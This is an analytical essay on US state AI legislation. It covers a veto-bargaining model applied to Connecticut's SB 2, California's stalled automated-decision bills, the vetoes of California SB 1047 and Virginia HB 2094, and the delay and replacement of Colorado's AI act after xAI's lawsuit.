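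On this scale of strictness, having no law is at 0 and the governor's preferred law is at 3. The governor prefers any bill between 0 and 6 to no law, because it is less than 3 points from that preferred law. A bill at 6 is exactly as far from it as no law is, and in this model, an indifferent governor signs. The governor would veto a bill at 7, which is 4 points away. The legislature wants the strictest law it can get, so it should pass a bill at 6.

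If the governor's preference moves to 4, no law is 4 points away and the limit becomes 8. The limit is always twice the governor's preference, up to the legislature's own 10:

| Strictness the governor wants | Strictest bill the governor will sign |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 |

Each one-point change in the governor's view is worth two points to the sponsor. That gives a sponsor good reason to spend months trying to persuade a governor, as Maroney did. It also gives the governor a reason to sound more hostile than he is.

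The model explains why a bill shrinks under a veto threat, but it predicts a compromise at 6, which both sides prefer to no law. To explain why the House would let a bill die, we have to add a second chamber and a deadline. Suppose the Senate passes a bill at 8 late in the session, and the governor's limit is 6. If the House passes it too, the governor vetoes it. If the House does nothing, the state still ends up with no law, but House leaders save floor time and avoid a public fight with the governor. They could amend the bill down to 6, but the Senate would have to vote again before the deadline. If House leaders don't know the governor's limit or don't have time to reach it, dropping the bill is their best option.

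### Bluffing, floor time and overrides

House leaders usually can't be sure how strict a bill the governor will sign. Suppose the governor says the limit is 6 on a scale of strictness, but it might really be 8, and there is time for only one attempt. A bill at 6 will certainly become law, while a bill at 8 will become law only if the governor is bluffing. If the leaders value each point of strictness equally, they should try the 8 only if they are more than 75 percent sure of a bluff, because a 75 percent chance of an 8 is worth the same as a certain 6.

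This helps explain why Ritter demanded in 2024 that the administration openly threaten a veto. A governor can easily back away from a private hint, but signing a bill after publicly promising to veto it would be embarrassing. The demand also shifted some of the blame for the bill's failure from Ritter to Lamont.

The basic model leaves out floor time, which is scarce in the last weeks of a session. Connecticut Public's *Here are some CT bills that didn’t pass in 2026* (2026) describes an eviction bill that Senate leaders said they had the votes to pass. They didn't bring it to a vote because the House couldn't pass it and they didn't want to spend the time. A veto threat has a similar effect, since leaders have little reason to spend hours debating a bill that will probably fail anyway.

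Connecticut's legislature can override a veto with two thirds of each chamber, or 24 senators and 101 representatives. SB 2 got exactly 24 Senate votes in 2024 and 32 in 2025, so the Senate could have overridden a veto by Lamont if all the bill's supporters had also voted to override. Some Democrats might not have, since voting for a bill is easier for them than overriding a governor of their own party. Whether the House had 101 votes is unknown.

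The model also treats the legislature as one actor with one preference, which may be its most serious omission for SB 2. In June 2025, after the session had ended, Ritter told a business forum that he could not get his arms around the idea of Connecticut going first, and joked, "Are we going to regulate the moon next?" (Krechevsky, 2025, *At HBJ event, Lamont, Dem, GOP leaders express skepticism on AI regulation*). If he meant it, the governor's consent alone might not have been enough to pass SB 2, because Ritter could also have stopped it.

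Ritter's comments are not conclusive, because a speaker who has just protected his party's governor may also want to defend the decision as his own. But similar bills failed that spring in Georgia, Iowa, Maryland and New Mexico, according to Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles*, and Lamont had no say there. The veto threat is a strong explanation for 2024, when Ritter said he was open to a vote unless Lamont threatened a veto, and Lamont then threatened one. It is probably only part of the explanation for 2025.

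### California's AB 2930 and AB 1018

California's two bills on automated decisions, both sponsored by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, stalled in the legislature with even less public explanation. AB 2930 passed the Assembly in 2024, and late amendments in the Senate narrowed it to employment. It died when the session ended on August 31 without a Senate floor vote.

Bauer-Kahan returned in 2025 with AB 1018, which again covered many areas, including apartment leases, school admissions and hiring. It would have required developers to evaluate their tools and given people rights to notice, correction and appeal. The bill passed the Assembly 50–16 on June 2, then cleared two Senate committees 11–2 and 5–2 (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 1018*, 2025). On September 12, with the session about to end, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill to 2026. CalMatters (2025) reported that the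 delay would allow more time for talks with Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents.

Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that the technology industry's concerns helped stop the bill. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan described the delay as a commitment to getting the legislation right. Both accounts could be accurate. Newsom's role is harder to judge because talks with a governor can be ordinary negotiation or a way to deliver a private veto threat.

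The Senate took the bill up again on August 21, 2026. By then, amendments had substantially narrowed it, according to OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), a business council's update for its members. One change exempted organizations that federal health privacy law already regulates. FastDemocracy, a bill tracker, shows that the bill was amended again on August 28 and, on August 30, put in line for a final Senate vote. California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists AB 1018 as dead. It did not pass before the two-year session ended, so a sponsor would have to introduce a new bill.

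The same legislature passed SB 947, which bars employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or fire workers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). That fall, Newsom signed workplace AI rules, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

### A useful filter, or a veto without public accountability?

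One view is that these stalls keep unready bills from becoming law. SB 2 gives this view some support, because its central definitions were still changing in 2024. The committee text of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered tools that were a "controlling factor" in a decision. The Senate version covered tools that were a "substantial factor", which includes many more. Colorado enacted a very similar bill that May and later had to delay and replace it, so Lamont's request for more time does not look unreasonable.

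The Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts, also objected to the wording of AB 1018, though it shared the bill's aim. In its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), the council agreed that people should not hand over their role as decision-makers to automated systems, but it opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Sponsors can fix a problem like that if they have another year.

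Critics can reply that stalling a bill gives a governor the result of a veto without the public record. A governor who vetoes a bill normally has to explain why, and legislators can then vote on an override. When the House never votes, its members don't have to take a position, and voters may not learn who stopped the bill. Lamont was somewhat accountable because he explained himself to reporters, but governors can also object in private. Connecticut Public reports that a 2025 bill on overdose prevention centers failed after Lamont privately opposed it at the last minute.

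The 2025 version of SB 2 fits the idea of a filter less well. Maroney had removed the most criticized duties, 32 of 36 senators had voted for the revised bill, and the House had three weeks left to examine it. CBIA still objected to the cost of human review. It also objected more generally to the effect that "any substantive regulation of AI use" might have on investment, which no redrafting could resolve. House leaders had better grounds for caution, since Maroney had rewritten the bill within a day and legislative staff expected it to cost the state $3 million or more in the next budget year.

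AB 1018 had almost a year for revisions after its first delay and came back narrower, but it failed again. Without a recorded vote or a public veto threat, there is no good way to tell whether senators still found faults in the text or opposed the policy itself. In Connecticut, by contrast, Ritter and the Senate Republican leader, Stephen Harding, both said at the June 2025 forum that they doubted any comprehensive AI bill could win enough support. Maroney's next attempt, SB 5 of 2026, took a different approach.

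## How two governors justified their vetoes: California SB 1047 and Virginia HB 2094

Unlike Ned Lamont of Connecticut, Gavin Newsom of California and Glenn Youngkin of Virginia each wrote a veto message, so readers can check their reasons against the bills. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier AI models, on September 29, 2024. Youngkin vetoed HB 2094, a bill on high-risk AI systems, on March 24, 2025.

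### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047 to reduce the risk that an AI model causes or materially enables a *critical harm*. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

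SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operations threshold every year. Only the legislature could have changed the dollar threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a *full shutdown*, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model the developer controlled. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model for critical harms, guard against them and decide when to shut the model down. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and put senior staff in charge of following it.

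Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, as recorded in AGORA, also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. Theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, would count as an incident if it raised the risk of a critical harm.

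The bill protected employees who warned the attorney general or the labor commissioner about a violation, or about a model they had reasonable cause to believe posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. "Employees" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers had to set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send each person who used it a monthly update.

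Under SB 1047, a developer would have faced a civil penalty for breaking the safety rules only if the violation harmed people or property, involved theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. A company that only failed to publish its protocol would have risked a court order but probably not a penalty.

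### The August amendments and the votes

Wiener had weakened the bill considerably the month before. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill. The audit dates come from the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047*.

| Provision | Before August 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
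| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Compliance statements | Under penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Civil penalties without harm or imminent risk | Possible | Removed |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent dollar threshold | No duties below $10 million |
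| Safety protocols | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions |
| First yearly audit | 2028 | 2026 |

The perjury clause had alarmed start-ups. Some critics claimed that developers could go to jail for honest mistakes about their models' safety, a claim Brookings lists among the misrepresentations of the bill. The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" mattered more in practice. Brookings thought it probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable, because courts have applied the reasonable care standard for hundreds of years. Requiring audits earlier was one of the few changes that made the bill stricter.

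The amendments weakened the bill but did not reduce opposition in the legislature. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the original bill cleared three Senate committees with no votes against it and passed the Senate 32–1 on May 21. The Assembly passed the amended version 48–16 on August 28, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the changes 30–9 the next day. By then, the bill had also divided the technology industry, with Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed and Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supportive, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

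### Would a start-up that fine-tunes a model fall under the bill?

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data, usually to improve it at a particular job. Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have counted as its developer, with all the duties above, only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 computing operations and spent more than $10 million on that computing.

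Suppose a start-up in Oakland downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and $200 million to train, then fine-tunes it on medical notes. At the same price for computing power, each $1 million the start-up spends buys 10^24 operations.

| Spending on fine-tuning | Operations | More than $10 million? | At least 3 × 10^25 operations? | New duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 2 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
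| $15 million | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| $40 million | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At this price, the start-up has no duties until it spends $30 million. If computing power fell to a third of this price, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $10 million, and the $10 million threshold would start to matter. A start-up that spent less than that would have no duties, however far prices fell. If the original model had cost $50 million to train, the fine-tuning rule would not apply. The blogger thezvi, a strong supporter of the bill, called the cost thresholds the "One Thing To Know" about it in *Guide to SB 1047*.

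The company that released the original model had more reason to worry than the start-up, because its safety protocol had to address the risk that others would modify the model. The company could also be liable if its model materially enabled a catastrophe after someone else had changed it. The bill was unclear about cheap modifications. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" included copies that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, so read literally, the start-up's $2 million version was neither a covered model nor a derivative. That was probably a drafting mistake, since the bill elsewhere required developers to test for the risks of modification, whatever the modification cost.

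In mid-September 2024, at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco, Newsom said he worried that SB 1047 could have a chilling effect, particularly on the open-source community. The bill would have imposed duties on few of the people who modify open models. But those people depend on large companies to release the models, and a company that feared liability for other people's changes might have stopped releasing its models.

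### Newsom's objections and the replies to them

Newsom (2024) never mentioned open source in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He made a more general point about innovation, noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also agreed with much of the case for the bill, writing that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He accepted that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Lamont's main objection to SB 2, that his state should not go first alone, was therefore not a reason for this veto.

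Newsom mainly objected that SB 1047 selected models by size rather than actual risk. He thought regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Supporters saw the size threshold as a way to spare smaller companies. A June 2024 analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they affected only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The worry about false security also applies to any law that covers only some risks, including the dozen or more AI bills Newsom said he had signed in the previous 30 days.

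Newsom added that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, or more so. He gave no example, but the bill did have a gap. If a company had spent $5 million training a model to design viruses, the model would have been exempt because it cost less than $100 million, even if the state agency had lowered the threshold for computing operations. As training gets cheaper, models as capable as the largest of 2024 could also fall below $100 million. The obvious remedy is to cover more models and companies, but that would have made the bill harder to reconcile with Newsom's concern for innovation. thezvi did not believe that Newsom really found the bill "insufficiently comprehensive".

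Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. How a model is used clearly matters for discrimination in hiring, because a model that writes advertisements poses less risk than one that ranks applicants. It matters less for the harms SB 1047 covered, because someone could ask a general-purpose chatbot for help with a weapon even if the company sells it as a writing tool. The bill's duties also applied to the model as a whole, so a developer would have written one safety protocol rather than a separate one for every function.

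Newsom's last main argument was that rules should follow from an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, and that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and to the state's own studies of threats to critical infrastructure. But SB 1047 already required developers to consider the institute's guidance, and it required the state's own guidance and auditing rules to be consistent with that guidance. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures that the developers already claimed to follow.

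The evidence for AI catastrophes was thin in 2024, since none had happened, but Newsom said the state should not wait for one. SB 1047 would have produced some of the missing evidence through test records, audits and incident reports. This is a better answer to his objection to collecting information than to his objection to liability, because a state can require reports without also penalizing developers under a standard nobody has yet tested on AI.

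### What HB 2094 covered and left out

Virginia Delegate Michelle Maldonado's bill, HB 2094, followed the high-risk template and had little to do with catastrophes. The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), listed nine kinds of consequential decisions. These included parole, pardons and marital status, as well as the usual ones such as jobs, housing and loans. The bill was due to take effect on July 1, 2026.

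Exclusions took up much of the bill's text. The "principal basis" test already excluded tools whose output a person meaningfully considered. The bill also excluded tools meant for a narrow procedural task or for preparing an assessment, along with 19 types of technology, from spreadsheets to self-driving cars. One of the 19 was technology that communicates with consumers and gives them information or recommendations, as long as its usage policy banned discriminatory and unlawful content.

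The bill also partly or fully exempted many companies in lending, insurance and health care, even though it named these as high-risk areas. Banks, mortgage lenders and insurers could avoid the new duties if their regulators already had suitable rules or guidance on high-risk AI. Telehealth providers and developers of systems that a federal agency had approved could avoid them too. Many administrative uses of AI in health care were also exempt.

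The bill was less clear about employment. It included "access to employment" in its list of decisions, but its definition of a consumer excluded anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context". An employer could have argued that this exclusion applied to job applicants, which would have removed most of the protection in one of the areas where people worry most about AI.

Companies could also do whatever was necessary to provide "a product or service specifically requested by a consumer". A landlord might have argued that an apartment was such a product. The bill made that kind of argument harder to win by requiring the company to prove that an exemption applied and courts to interpret exemptions narrowly.

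Consumer advocates thought the exclusions went too far. EPIC, a privacy group, argued in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that the exclusions would have made the bill "almost meaningless in practice". Industry groups asked Youngkin to veto the bill because they thought it would stifle innovation.

The maximum penalty was $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful. If each rejection counted as a separate violation, a landlord who rejected 200 tenants without the required explanations could have owed up to $200,000, or $2 million if the violations were willful. The landlord would probably have had a chance to avoid these penalties, because the attorney general would have had to consider before suing whether the violation could be fixed, and could then have allowed 45 days to fix it. A company that found and fixed its own violation in that time would also have had a defense,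 provided it otherwise complied.

The bill's 21–19 win in the Senate left no votes to spare, since Democrats held exactly 21 of the 40 seats.

### Youngkin's objections and the bill's text

Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 hours before his midnight deadline, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. His explanation, the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025), is much shorter than Newsom's and mostly about business. He said the bill would reduce new jobs, investment and access to technology. He also said that in August 2024 his administration had reached its goal of helping to launch 10,000 start-ups.

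Youngkin's strongest argument was that the bill put an "especially onerous burden" on small firms and start-ups without large legal departments. HB 2094 lacked the partial exemption that Colorado's law gave deployers with fewer than 50 employees, although WilmerHale considered the Virginia bill more business-friendly overall. A three-person recruiting firm that let a tool reject applicants automatically would have had to complete the same assessment as a national chain. The firm could have avoided this by having someone seriously review the tool's output, but that would also take up a small firm's time.

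Youngkin also called the bill's framework rigid, which is only partly true. A company's risk program had to be reasonable in light of the latest version of a standard such as the federal AI risk framework, so the requirements could change without a new law. The attorney general could also approve other frameworks. But the definitions and the long list of excluded technologies were written into the bill, so only the legislature could have changed them if, for example, companies began to use chatbots to screen tenants.

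His third argument was that existing laws already cover discrimination, privacy, data use and libel. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had made a similar argument in a letter asking him to veto the bill. The argument has some force because HB 2094, like Colorado's law, did not make any new kind of discrimination illegal. It mostly added procedures, which could have made the existing laws easier to use. A tenant who doesn't know that software rejected her is unlikely to suspect that the software discriminated. Under HB 2094, she would have learned that the landlord used AI. If the rejection relied on personal data she had not supplied, she would also have learned the main reasons for it.

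Youngkin's weakest reason for vetoing HB 2094 was his Executive Order 30. He cited the 2024 order, which set safeguards for AI in the state's executive branch, as proof that he supported responsible AI. Businesses that contract with state agencies also have to meet its standards, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, but the order does not protect a tenant whose landlord has no state contract. HB 2094 did not apply to government bodies, so the two would have covered mostly separate areas, and the order was not a substitute for the bill.

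### Why neither legislature overrode the veto

California and Virginia both require a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, but they count the two thirds differently. California counts all members, so being absent or not voting has the same effect as voting no (Micheli, 2025). The Assembly has 80 seats and the Senate has 40 (Ballotpedia, *California State Legislature*). Virginia requires two thirds of the members present, and those votes must also make up a majority of all elected members (Virginia Legislative Information System).

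| Chamber | Votes needed to override | Votes for the bill at final passage | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Assembly | 54 of 80 | 48 | 6 |
| California Senate | 27 of 40 | 30 | None |
| Virginia House | 67 of 100, if all attend | 52 | 15 |
| Virginia Senate | 27 of 40, if all attend | 21 | 6 |

Supporters of SB 1047 could have overridden Newsom's veto if six of the 15 Assembly members who didn't vote on the bill had joined them and nobody had changed sides. But California's legislature very rarely overrides vetoes. It last did so in 1979, according to CalMatters, or in 1980, according to Dayen (2023). LAist's *Legislators could override nearly every Newsom veto. Why don’t they?* reports that nearly all of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed the year he vetoed SB 1047 had passed with more than two thirds of the vote. SB 1047 was one of the few exceptions. The legislature overrode none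 of the vetoes, which a political scientist interviewed by LAist attributed to party loyalty and self-protection.

Virginia's two-thirds rule counts only members who are present, so absences could have helped an override. But even if all 52 delegates who had supported the bill voted to override, at least 20 of the 46 who had opposed it would have had to be absent, because 52 is two thirds of 78. The House sustained the veto, so the Senate did not have to vote. House Democrats tried to override 13 of Youngkin's vetoes that day and failed each time (Schmidt, 2025). Schmidt describes the attempts as symbolic, in a year when every House seat was up for election.

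### Opposite complaints, the same appeal to innovation

Newsom faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, while Youngkin faulted HB 2094 for burdening businesses of every size. Each bill addressed the other governor's main objection fairly well. HB 2094 regulated AI by how companies used it in decisions about jobs and housing, which is close to what Newsom said he wanted. SB 1047 placed almost no burden on small firms, the group Youngkin was most specifically concerned about.

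The governors' objections are not inconsistent, since the bills addressed different harms and the governors had different politics, but they make it hard to design a bill that would satisfy both. Critics can object that a bill covering only large companies ignores the dangers small ones can pose, or that a bill covering everyone imposes requirements small firms cannot afford to meet. One possible compromise is to cover all companies that use AI for important decisions but give small ones fewer duties, as Colorado did. That would answer Youngkin's point about legal departments, though not his broader claim that such rules discourage investment.

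Each governor made the broader claim that the bill he vetoed threatened innovation, which is the hardest claim to test against a bill's text. Almost any new duty costs something, so a governor can say that it threatens innovation. In their veto messages, neither governor estimated the cost or named a company that would leave. Newsom worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, while Youngkin predicted that HB 2094 "would harm the creation of new jobs". Youngkin's prediction needed more evidence because it was more definite, but he supported it only with his administration's economic record.

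### What the messages show about motive

A veto message shows which reasons a governor was willing to defend in public, but not how much each one mattered to him or whether he left others out. Secondhand accounts can also include claims that aren't in the message. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that Newsom blocked SB 1047 because its application and consequences were unclear, but he made no such complaint in his message. National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) includes an estimate of nearly $30 million in compliance costs in its summary of Youngkin's reasons, although his message contains no cost figure.

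Some supporters of SB 1047 thought Newsom's veto was a political calculation. thezvi pointed to the heavy lobbying and found the stated reasons too implausible to be sincere. But people often believe weak arguments, so a weak argument is poor evidence of a hidden motive. Newsom's choice of advisers is somewhat better evidence of whom he trusted. Fortune (2024) reports that he asked Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, to lead work on new guardrails. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million.

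In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, uses computing power to decide which developers it covers. So his objection to size thresholds was probably not decisive, at least for a law with lighter requirements. He may have cared more about liability and the other burdens on developers, or he may have changed his mind after hearing from experts.

The theory that Newsom was preparing to run for president has less direct support. In October 2023, Dayen reported speculation that Newsom was using vetoes to look more moderate before a White House campaign, but that report concerned other bills and came almost a year before the SB 1047 veto. Dayen also noted that frequent vetoes are normal in California, where governors had rejected at least 10 percent of bills in every year but one since 2004. Ambition could also have explained the opposite decision, since commentators could have said that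 Newsom signed SB 1047 to run for president as the governor who stood up to big technology companies.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz saw Youngkin's veto as consistent with the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation and with broader Republican priorities. That is plausible, but he mentions neither the president nor federal policy in his veto message. He also had an ordinary partisan reason to veto a Democratic bill. That session he rejected 157 of the 915 measures (17 percent) the Democratic legislature sent him, which Schmidt describes as the most aggressive use of the veto by a Virginia governor in decades.

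Youngkin's actions on other AI bills help show what he objected to in HB 2094. He signed a bill, also sponsored by Maldonado, that made it a crime to use synthetic media to commit fraud, according to Gentry Locke, a law firm. He sent another AI bill back with amendments. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, the amendments clarified the language about a human decision-maker and removed a requirement that people be able to challenge the use of an AI tool.

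Youngkin could have sent HB 2094 back in the same way, for example with an exemption for small firms. The Democrats had the simple majority needed in each chamber to accept the change. He vetoed the bill instead, so he probably objected to its general duties for private companies and not only to the cost for small ones.

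## How Colorado's law was delayed and replaced before it took effect

Governor Jared Polis of Colorado had some of the same doubts about SB 24-205 that Ned Lamont had about Connecticut's SB 2, but he signed it on May 17, 2024, and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They tried twice in 2025 and agreed only on a delay. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and on May 14 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments.

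### Polis signs "with reservations"

The Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups urged Polis to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He signed it but put his objections in a letter to legislators. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that he appreciated the sponsors' interest in preventing discrimination and noted that few states had tried to regulate AI on this scale. He hoped the law would further a national conversation, and he wanted industry to use the time before it took effect to "fine tune the provisions".

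In his most specific objection, Polis wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated the results of using an AI system regardless of the firm's intent. JD Supra's *Colorado’s First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* describes the letter and the duties he criticized. The objection overstates how new the idea was, since federal employment law has covered some unintentional discrimination since the 1970s. But it anticipated the argument the US Justice Department made against the law two years later.

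Industry groups saw the letter as a chance to press their objections. On May 24, a week after the signing, a coalition that said it represented thousands of Colorado companies thanked Polis for his concerns and repeated its own. In *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), the copy of its message published by AFSA, a lenders' trade association, the coalition complained that the "overwhelming majority" of its concerns "remain unaddressed". In June, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, jointly committed to revising the law. Companies now had a reason to put off spending on compliance, because they knew the law would probably change before they had to follow it.

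### Two attempts in 2025 end in a delay

Rodriguez introduced a revision, SB 25-318, near the end of the 2025 session. It had narrower definitions and more exemptions for small firms, but business and consumer groups did not agree on the text, and he abandoned it on May 5. The same day, Polis, Weiser, Senator Michael Bennet, Denver's mayor Mike Johnston and other leading Democrats signed a letter asking the legislature to delay the law until January 2027, as Rocky Mountain Voice reports. The law was due to start in nine months, and Weiser would have to enforce it. The session ended without a delay.

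Polis called a special session that August, mainly to deal with a budget shortfall, and also put the AI law on the agenda. Rodriguez proposed replacing much of the act with disclosure duties. His bill would also have made developers and deployers *jointly and severally liable* for discrimination, meaning a person who won a lawsuit could collect the full amount from either firm. The talks broke down mainly over who should pay damages.

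Businesses disagreed on that question. A landlord who buys a scoring tool cannot inspect the model and wants the software firm to pay for its flaws. The firm does not want to pay for mistakes made by hundreds of landlords whose use of the tool it cannot see. Joint liability suits a rejected applicant best, because she does not have to work out which firm was at fault. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the parties could agree only on a later start. Legislators cut the bill to one change, moving the law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

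### What xAI argued

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) counts six constitutional claims, which Jenner & Block group into four theories: free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection.

The speech argument is that building an AI model is a form of expression. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, xAI said complying would require it to redesign, retrain or constrain Grok so that its answers matched Colorado's view of fairness. xAI also objected to disclosing how it reduces bias. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* lists the precedents for the speech argument. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated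 a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples.

These cases help xAI more with a chatbot's answers than with a tenant score, which is part of a business decision rather than a message to the public. The act also covered Grok only when someone used it as a substantial factor in a consequential decision. It would have applied if a Denver landlord asked Grok to rank applicants, but not if someone asked Grok a question about politics.

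xAI's commerce argument was that Colorado was regulating work done elsewhere. The company is organized in Nevada, has its headquarters in California and has no Colorado office, yet the act covered any system that affected even one Colorado resident. This is probably its weaker ground. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork, although most of the farms it affected were in other states.

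The vagueness claim was that companies could not tell from the law's key terms what they had to do. Weiser could clarify the terms by regulation, but in April 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect, he had issued no final rules, so the claim had some merit.

### The Justice Department joins on equal protection

On April 24, the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department had never before intervened in a challenge to a state's AI regulation. The department argues that the act violates the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from denying people the equal protection of the laws. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) objects to the act's duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact and to its exemption for tools meant to advance diversity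 or "redress historic discrimination".

Suppose the tenant-scoring tool approves 60 percent of applicants of one race and 40 percent of another. The department's reasoning is that the software firm can close the gap only by considering race, so a state that holds the firm responsible for the gap is pushing it to discriminate. But a firm could often do something else, such as drop a factor like the applicant's postcode that widens the gap and does little to predict who pays the rent. The act also covered only *unlawful* effects, so the gap alone would not have proved a violation. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted claims based on discriminatory effects under the federal Fair Housing Act, though it warned that they must not lead to racial quotas. If the department's argument invalidated Colorado's duty, it would also cast doubt on part of federal housing law.

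The diversity exemption was easier to challenge because it treated the same conduct differently depending on its purpose. Colorado could have answered that the exemption limited only the AI act and did not legalize anything that civil rights law forbids.

Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* reports that the complaint also approvingly quotes Polis's fear that the law could "tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market". The complaint quotes similar concerns from five other Colorado Democrats, including Weiser, the defendant.

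### Why Colorado stopped enforcing a law that no court had struck down

Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines, rather than fight the request to block the law, because legislators might soon replace the act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. Under the terms described in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), Colorado could not investigate or penalize any violation that happened up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Once Colorado either issued final rules or passed a new law, xAI had 28 days to file a new request or complaint, if it still needed one.

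The judge approved a pause in the dispute that both sides had requested, without deciding whether the act was constitutional. StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* reports Weiser's position that he would not enforce the act while the state reconsidered it. Rocky Mountain Voice called him "a defendant who stopped defending". He was running for governor at the time and had wanted a delay since 2025. Another possible explanation is that few lawyers would spend months defending a statute its own sponsor was rewriting.

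### How the 2026 agreement came together

Polis had published a proposal in March, before the lawsuit, that replaced the bias audits and detailed mitigation plans with notices to consumers. His office said the proposal had broad support from industry and consumer advocates. The developer would be liable for discrimination if the customer had used the tool as designed, and the customer would be liable if it had altered the tool or used it in a way the developer did not intend.

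Even so, with two weeks left in the session, legislators had not introduced a bill. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, told Bloomberg that waiting until the end was "par for the course" on such a complex topic. Rodriguez and the Senate president, James Coleman, introduced SB 26-189 on May 1. It passed the Senate on May 7, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, and Polis signed it a week later. Seven Republican senators cosponsored it.

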